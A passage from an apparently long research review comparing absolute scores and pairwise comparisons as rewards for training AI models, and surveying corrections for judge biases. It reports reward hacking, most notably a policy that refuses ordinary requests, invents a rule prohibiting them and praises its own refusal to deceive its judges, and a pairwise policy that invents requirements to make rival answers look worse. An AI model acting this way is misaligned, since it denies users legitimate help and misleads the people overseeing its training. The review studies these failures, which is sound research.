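Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image with an extreme score can get an advantage as high as 2.65, but if the images' win rates are evenly spaced, the best one gets only 1.53. If very dark images sometimes got exceptionally high scores, the conversion would slow the drift toward darkness. Wang and colleagues didn't test this possible explanation.

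They did run a useful control experiment, in which they converted the UnifiedReward scores to win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. This changed the form of the reward but not the judge. The table shows how well the resulting models followed instructions on two benchmarks.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
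| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues report that converting the scores by itself substantially reduced the darkening. But the conversion accounted for only 12% of the pairwise judge's lead over absolute scores on UniGenBench and 26% on GenEval. The form of the reward may therefore explain much of the reduction in hacking, while the different judge explains most of the improvement in following instructions.

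The evidence about hacking is a set of example images, with no measurement of how dark they were. The other quality scores don't settle the question, because the policy trained on UnifiedReward scores beat the untrained model on all three image-quality measures that hadn't served as rewards, even though its images had become darker.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random errors don't favor darker images, so a more relevant test would have reversed verdicts only in favor of the darker image.

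*ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in generated driving videos. Training on absolute scores sometimes produced reward-hacking artifacts, while training on pairwise rewards consistently gave vehicles better shapes, textures and lighting. The comparison covers only five driving scenarios and 200 training steps, and it also relies on example images.

### One judge, several ways of asking

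In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the judging protocol more cleanly. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) and GRPO settings, changing only how the judge evaluated each group of eight images. They then measured how often HPSv2.1, a separate scoring model, scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

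The best method compared every pair in both orders and gave each image one point per win and half a point per tie. Its win rate over the original model was 10.2 percentage points higher than absolute scoring's and 11.4 points higher than batch ranking's. It also beat pairwise comparison in a single order. Batch ranking is relative too, but it did slightly worse than absolute scoring, so making judgments relative isn't enough to raise the win rate.

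Inconsistent rankings may be part of the reason. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the images in a group and asked the judge to rank them again, at least one image's advantage changed sign in 89% of groups. Comparing two images at a time, in both orders, avoids most order bias and any influence from a third image.

The experiment measures quality rather than exploitation, but two of its findings are relevant. People also preferred the images from the policy trained on two-order comparisons, and that policy's lead on HPSv2.1, a separate scorer, grew when training lasted three times as long. If the policy had been exploiting its judge more than the others, longer training would probably have reduced this lead. However, HPSv2.1 is a version of the scorer that encouraged oversaturated colors in *Pref-GRPO*, so it could miss that kind of exploitation or even reward it.

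*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that training with a pairwise judge gave better safety results than training with absolute scores. Its main results use absolute scores because the researchers prioritized usefulness, which suggests a possible trade-off between safety and usefulness.

### Two hacked runs out of four

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model that scores one answer at a time with one that reads four answers together and scores them all at once. The policy they trained, Molmo2-4B, answers questions about images and videos. They trained it four times with separate scoring and report one run with joint scoring. In the table, an adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. The penalty weight sets how strongly training discourages the policy from moving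 away from its starting point. WildVision is a benchmark on which the original model won 54.6% of comparisons.

| Scoring | Weights trained | Learning rate, millionths | Penalty weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Smaller adapter | 5 | 0.02 | Stable, 55.8% on WildVision |
| Separate | Larger adapter | 5 | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks |
| Separate | Full model | 5 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
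| Separate | Full model | 1 | 0.5 | Hallucination rate of 38.5%, 53.4% on WildVision |
| Joint | Full model | 10 | 0.05 | Stable, 60.2% on WildVision |

Two of the four runs with separate scoring ended in reward hacking. In one, the policy answered every question with exclamation marks. Yang and colleagues conclude that joint scoring avoids this instability entirely, but one successful run is weak evidence. If joint scoring also led to hacking half the time, a single run would have an even chance of avoiding it.

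The joint run also used a higher learning rate than any other run, which would tend to speed up exploitation, but its penalty was two and a half times as strong as in both hacked runs, which would tend to slow it down. None of the runs with separate scoring used the same combination of learning rate and penalty.

The joint reward model was probably also more accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same smaller dataset, joint scoring averaged 64.8% across six tests and separate scoring averaged 54.0%. With a different base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were much closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%. Repeating the policy training with those two reward models would better show whether joint scoring reduces exploitation for reasons other than accuracy.

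Yang and colleagues also point out that the reward rose steadily during the joint run but stayed flat with separate scoring. But a rising reward doesn't show that the answers are improving, since the rewards in *Pref-GRPO* kept rising while the images got worse.

### When small judges imitate a stronger one

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that comparisons don't prevent exploitation. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its judgments. The small judges supplied the rewards for training policies, which the gold-standard judge graded at different stages. If a policy's scores rise with its own judge but fall with the gold-standard judge, it has learned to exploit the small judge's weaknesses.

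Judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first were easy to exploit. With absolute scoring, most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained with, but by the end of training the gold-standard judge gave them low scores. Using larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Neither detailed rubrics nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

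A pairwise judge that didn't reason before judging also led to severe reward hacking, even though it agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90% of test pairs. Replacing scores with win rates therefore didn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Scores from the gold-standard judge kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges, so these policies seemed to do much better. The judges' accuracy in ordinary tests doesn't explain this. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly less (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (0.88).

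When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the most successful policy was deceiving both judges. That policy, trained with absolute scores from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that supposedly prohibited them and praised its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge gave such answers high scores even after the researchers added instructions aimed at this kind of deception.

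The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies exploited the small judges but no longer scored well with the gold-standard one. One interpretation is that a close imitation of a strong judge shares its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the imitation can exploit the original too.

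The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, where it compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table shows the scores of two policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024. Style control statistically adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

| Training judge | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts, no style control |
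|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring, 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Pairwise comparison, 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

With style control, the policy trained on comparisons scored about as well as o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, which got 92.4% on creative writing and 86.8% on hard prompts. The policy's scores don't reflect real ability, because it got them with answers designed to deceive the judge.

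On creative writing, the two policies' scores with style control were too close to distinguish, but on hard prompts the policy trained on comparisons was far ahead. Style control lowered that policy's scores by 8 and 11 points and raised the other policy's by 4 to 5 points. This suggests that the policy trained on comparisons also gained more from length and formatting, though style control can't fully separate those features from the rest of the deception.

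These results don't establish that pairwise training leads to more exploitation in general. The pairwise judge was twice as large as the absolute one. Arena-Hard-V2 also uses the comparison format in which the pairwise policy learned to win. And because pairwise training took much longer, Liu and colleagues trained only one policy with a pairwise reasoning judge. They started it from Llama 3.1 8B, which had produced the policy most successful at deceiving GPT-4.1 after training on absolute scores. Policies that started from two Qwen models and trained on absolute scores did much worse on the benchmark, so a pairwise policy that started from one of those models might have done worse too.

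### Making the other answer look worse

A policy trained on absolute scores can exploit its judge only by making its own answer look better, while a policy trained on comparisons can also make the rival answer look worse. The pairwise policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, then meet them in its own answer. The rival answer was written without seeing these requirements and didn't meet them. The judge, GPT-4.1, tended to treat them as part of the request and marked the rival answer down for not meeting them.

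In the Bradley-Terry model, the two kinds of deception add up:

P(i beats j) = σ((s_i + u) − (s_j − v))

Here u is the number of points that answer i gains by deceptively making itself look better, and v is the number it takes from the other answer. If two answers are equally good, self-praise that gains one of them 1 point raises its probability of winning from 50% to 73%. If that answer also takes 1 point from the other, the probability rises to 88%. In absolute scoring, v is always zero, because the judge doesn't see the other answer.

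In batch ranking, one answer could in principle lower the scores of all the others in its group or change the order among them. None of the works cited here reports a policy that learned to do this.

Comparison can also protect against some deceptions. The policy trained on absolute scores won only 39% of comparisons on hard prompts, which include difficult programming and mathematics questions. Refusing to answer probably looks worse beside a correct solution than alone. Comparison gave less protection in creative writing, where the same policy won about 90% of the time.

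During training, however, the answers being compared all come from the same policy. If one answer in a group of eight refuses a reasonable request, the judge can spot the mistake by comparing it with the other seven. If all eight refuse, the judge has no helpful answer to compare them with, and it rewards the most convincing refusal. Similarly, if every answer contains invented requirements, the judge gives the highest reward to the answer whose requirements it rates most believable, which keeps training the policy to deceive more convincingly.

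Win rates also hide this process from developers who monitor only the rewards. With absolute scores, a sudden rise in the average reward can be a sign that the policy has found a trick. The average win rate within a group is always 1/2, whether the answers are improving, getting worse or becoming more deceptive. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. They discovered the deception by reading the answers. The comparison with GPT-4o would not have revealed it, because the policy's results kept improving according to both the training judge and the gold-standard judge.

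## What controls the biases that comparisons leave?

A judge's preference for length, tone or formatting can remain after both group normalization and a switch from scores to comparisons. Developers can correct it in the judge, in the rewards, or during policy training. The main difficulty is telling a bias from a real difference in quality, since longer or more confident answers are sometimes better.

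### Training the judge on attractive wrong answers

Better instructions may not be enough, since the policies Liu and colleagues trained still exploited judges that had detailed rubrics. PREPAIR has the judge analyze each answer separately before comparing them, but it doesn't retrain the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* retrains the judge using pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For each pair, GPT-4o writes additional wrong answers that emphasize a feature the judge should ignore, such as a confident tone or invented citations. GPT-4o then checks that the good answer is still the best, and this check removes 11.9% of the examples.

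A pairwise judge is first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. It is then trained with GRPO, which gives it a point for each correct verdict. A reward model that scores single answers is trained to score the good answer above all the wrong answers at once.

The same paper introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases. It measures how often a correct verdict becomes wrong after the researchers introduce a potential source of bias:

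| Judge | Ordinary training | Bias-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Absolute scoring, Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Absolute scoring, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The rows don't show whether comparing is less biased than scoring, because the pairwise figures include three biases, including order bias, that the benchmark doesn't test in absolute scoring. Most of the improvement came from the new examples. Adding them to the scoring version of Qwen2.5 without changing the training objective lowered its rate from 33.3% to 14.4%. This came with a loss of 2.6 to 4 percentage points on JudgeBench, the set of difficult pairs that Xu and colleagues also used.

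The trained judges may have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the added features would be about equally accurate with and without them, but the pairwise judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. For length, tone and other stylistic features, both the training examples and the test put the feature in the worse answer. The judge may therefore have learned to treat confidence or length as a sign of a mistake, which could teach a policy to write hesitant or very short answers. Adding the same features to the better answers would test this.

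*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a judge's training can affect the length of a policy's answers. It compares two pairwise judges, one trained with people's written feedback and one trained only on the correct verdicts. Each judge supplied rewards for 100 steps of GRPO. The policy trained with the written-feedback judge gave shorter answers, and four other models preferred them by an average margin of about 13%.

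### Correcting the judge's confidence

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches people's choices. When it gives an answer a 70% chance of being better, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. But a judge can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about particular kinds of pairs. For example, it might give longer answers an 80% chance when people prefer them only 65% of the time, and make the opposite error on other pairs.

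*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as an error of this kind. Its method, CallM, uses multicalibration, which makes the judge's confidence match people's choices within many overlapping groups of pairs:

1. The judge compares pairs of answers that people have also compared, and reports its confidence each time.
2. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The difference between the two lists describes the pair.
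3. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to find groups of pairs on which the judge is too confident or not confident enough, then corrects its confidence.

Without any change to the judge, the error associated with length fell from 22.5% to 5.6% on 73,900 comparisons of answers to safety-related prompts, and the error associated with order fell from 12.3% to 2.8%. These percentages measure the largest accumulated gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices. The share of verdicts that matched people's choices rose from 63% to 69%.

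CallM can correct biases that nobody has named if the numbers describing the pairs capture the pattern of errors. In a test on 1,000 groups formed without reference to any known bias, CallM reduced the largest error among them by a median of 52% across five datasets. Naming a bias helps further. For example, also telling CallM which answer was longer cut the remaining length error on the safety-related prompts by about half.

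Because CallM learns from people's choices, it can keep a preference for length where people share it. But if people choose long answers out of habit, the corrected judge will favor them too. CallM also needs many human labels. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, the order error was still 13.4% after the correction. During training, a policy may start writing answers unlike those that people labeled, so the correction could become outdated.

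### Subtracting what length predicts

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that needs no human labels. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. The method fits a smooth curve to the scores of many answers to predict score from length, then subtracts the prediction from each score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

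The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across the reward models tested. It also improved the accuracy of 33 reward models at picking the better of two answers by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then tested the corrected scores in training. Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst for direct preference optimization. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2 and are statistically adjusted for length.

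| Scores used to pick the answers | Win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9% | 1,967 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Scores minus a fixed penalty per character | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Scores minus what length predicts | 51.4% | 1,867 |

The corrected scores stopped answers from getting longer and raised the win rate by almost 10 points. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, but developers have to choose its size for each reward model. On eight other benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, the average was 61.9 with the corrected scores and 60.5 with the original ones, so the improvement wasn't limited to a test that uses an AI judge.

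In GRPO, a developer could apply the same correction before subtracting the group average. In the example with four answers, the judge adds 0.01 points per word. If the average quality in a large set of earlier answers was 6 at every length, the score predicted from length is 7 for a 100-word answer and 9 for a 300-word answer.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
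| True quality | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Length in words | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Judge's score | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Score that length predicts | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Corrected score | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Resulting advantage | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 | 0 |

The correction removes the bias completely, so the advantages match the true qualities. The large set of earlier answers matters because the long answers in this group happen to be worse than the short ones, so a curve fitted to these four answers alone would show only half the bonus.

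The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length. Suppose instead that the prompts call for detailed explanations, the average quality is 5.5 at 100 words and 6.5 at 300 words, and the judge has no bias.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| True quality and judge's score | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Advantage without correction | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
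| Score that length predicts | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Corrected score | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Advantage with correction | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The correction now does harm, because Answer 2 gets as much encouragement as the better Answer 4, and Answer 3 as much discouragement as the worse Answer 1. The corrected scores would be the same if this judge did add 0.01 points per word. The method can't distinguish a biased judge from an accurate one here, because both give longer answers higher scores. Huang and colleagues let developers subtract only part of the prediction, but to choose that part well, developers need to know how much of the relationship between length and score is bias.

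### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, don't try to estimate the judge's bias. Their method, GR3, reduces the reward of every answer according to its length relative to the group:

new reward = r_i / (1 + α·ℓ_i/mean(ℓ))

Here ℓ_i is the length of answer i, and α sets how strongly length reduces the reward. With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and an answer twice as long keeps 60%.

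They argue against the more common length penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. A subtracted penalty is the same for good and bad answers, so a policy can raise its reward by writing very short answers, however bad they are. Multiplication prevents this for useless answers, since a reward of 0 stays 0 at any length. An answer with a reward of 0.9 gains nine times as much from being brief as an answer with a reward of 0.1. In their tests, subtracting a penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

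The chat experiments used a reward model that scores single answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult prompts:

| Training | Benchmark score | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

GR3 gained slightly more than GRPO without making the answers longer. But it favors shorter answers even when the judge has no length bias. In a group that averages 200 words, a 300-word answer needs a reward about 28% higher than a 100-word answer's to end up with the same adjusted reward. Li and colleagues choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a positive advantage, but a longer good answer doesn't have the same protection.

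Group normalization weakens the argument for multiplication. If two answers both have a reward of 0.1, GR3 makes the longer one's reward slightly lower, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Two answers with rewards of 0.9 would get the same advantages. When rewards tie, length therefore determines the advantages just as strongly for poor answers as for good ones, unless all the rewards are 0.

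Multiplication can also make a shared offset harmful again. Suppose a 100-word answer has a reward of 0.35 and a 300-word answer has a reward of 0.50. GR3 changes these to 0.30 and 0.33, so the longer answer stays ahead. If a lenient judge adds 0.4 to both original rewards, GR3 changes them to 0.64 and 0.60, and the shorter answer wins. Li and colleagues' chat experiments largely avoid this problem because they first subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels any shared offset in the reward model's scores.

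Subtracting a length penalty can work if it doesn't reward every cut. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a judge that scores answers from −5 to 5. The answers grew longer, but the reasoning before them did not. The researchers added one penalty that starts when an answer exceeds 1,024 tokens and another that starts when it exceeds the reasoning by more than 512 tokens. Below these limits, shortening an answer doesn't increase its reward. They report that length then increased more steadily.

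### Length control with a pairwise judge

NVIDIA combines a length correction with comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, a pairwise judge gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. To save computation, the judge compares only enough pairs to link all the answers in a group. The rewards from these comparisons then receive two adjustments:

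- A length adjustment favors the shorter answers in each group. It adds up to zero across the group, and developers can set its strength separately for the reasoning and the final answer.
- A conciseness bonus goes only to high-quality answers, so the policy can't earn it by writing short, bad ones.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same adjustments but compares every pair of answers in the group. NVIDIA therefore still found a use for length control after adopting pairwise comparisons.

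But this growth isn't clear evidence that the judge favored long answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes it as "different from reward hacking" because it occurred mostly in the reasoning, which the judge doesn't see. Length control can shorten reasoning regardless of why it grew, so its success wouldn't show that it had corrected a bias in the judge.

### Finding new biases during training

A length correction does nothing about a judge's other preferences, and developers can't list all of these in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for them while the policy trains. Their method is called Dynalize:

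1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, along with their scores and whether each had a positive or negative advantage.
2. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty.
3. A judge checks every new answer against the current penalties, and each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

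Baldo and colleagues tested this on clinical counseling and creative writing, using reward models that score answers one at a time. The table shows average results on outside benchmarks late in training, with each run's best result in parentheses.

| Reward | Counseling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.39 (3.69) | 56.0 (58.9) |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.84 (3.92) | 60.8 (62.1) |

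Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while benchmark results declined. Stopping that training at its best point would have prevented much of the decline, but the runs with penalties peaked higher.

Some of the habits would be hard to predict. In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when training used only the reward model. In creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic," regardless of the prompt. Beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge that sees a single answer has little reason to object. The habit is visible only across many prompts, so neither absolute scoring nor a comparison within one group can reveal it.

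A penalty has to start before nearly all answers have the habit it targets, because group normalization cancels a penalty that applies equally to a whole group. If all 16 answers in a group begin with "Okay" and each loses 0.5 points, subtracting the group average removes the penalty. When 60% of answers have a habit, nearly every group contains some answers without it. At 99%, if the habit were equally likely in every answer, all 16 answers would have it in about 85% of groups, and the penalty would have no effect in those groups.

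Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs based on the habits they had discovered to the original 30,000, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The new policy hacked this reward model too, mostly through different habits. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the correction or the remaining weaknesses.

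Developers can also recalibrate a judge during the run. They would track answer length and task success. If answers grew longer without any improvement in task success, they would adjust the judge before continuing. This requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the judge.

### Correcting scores and correcting comparisons

The corrections differ in the kinds of judgment on which researchers have tested them and in the biases they cover:

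| Correction | Tested with | Biases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware judge training | Scores and comparisons | 12 named in advance |
| CallM | Comparisons | Named biases, and others that its description of the answers captures |
| Post-hoc reward calibration | Scores, and GPT-4's comparisons with a fixed model | Features that developers choose and can measure, such as length or formatting |
| GR3 | Scores | Length |
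| NVIDIA's length control | Comparisons | Length |
| Evolving penalties | Scores | Habits discovered during training |

A correction designed for scores may not work on win rates. Suppose the pairwise judge favors long answers only when quality is equal, as it did with assertive answers in the earlier example. In a group of two short and two long answers, all equally good, the short ones have win rates of 1/6 and the long ones 5/6. Another group has one short and one long answer at quality 5, and one of each at quality 7. The short and long answers have win rates of 0 and 1/3 at quality 5, and 2/3 and 1 at quality 7. The gap between short and long answers of equal quality is therefore 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second.

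The judge has the same preference in both groups, but it raises a long answer's win rate by 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. If the two kinds of group are equally common, the average bonus for a long answer is 1/2. Subtracting that average from each long answer's win rate leaves it 1/6 too high in the first group and 1/6 too low in the second.

It would be more accurate to correct each comparison before calculating win rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, with a bias of b points per word, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are

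(q_i − q_j) + b·(z_i − z_j)

where q is quality and z is length. Subtracting the second term gives the log-odds for answers of equal length. For example, if b is 0.005 and two answers are equally good, a 200-word advantage gives the longer one a 73% chance of winning. The correction returns this to 50%. The average of an answer's corrected probabilities could then replace its win rate.

This calculation requires the judge's confidence in each comparison, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate it, because a single win doesn't show how much length contributed. The calculation also requires a value for b, which can't be estimated from the judge's verdicts alone because they don't distinguish a preference for length from longer answers actually being better.
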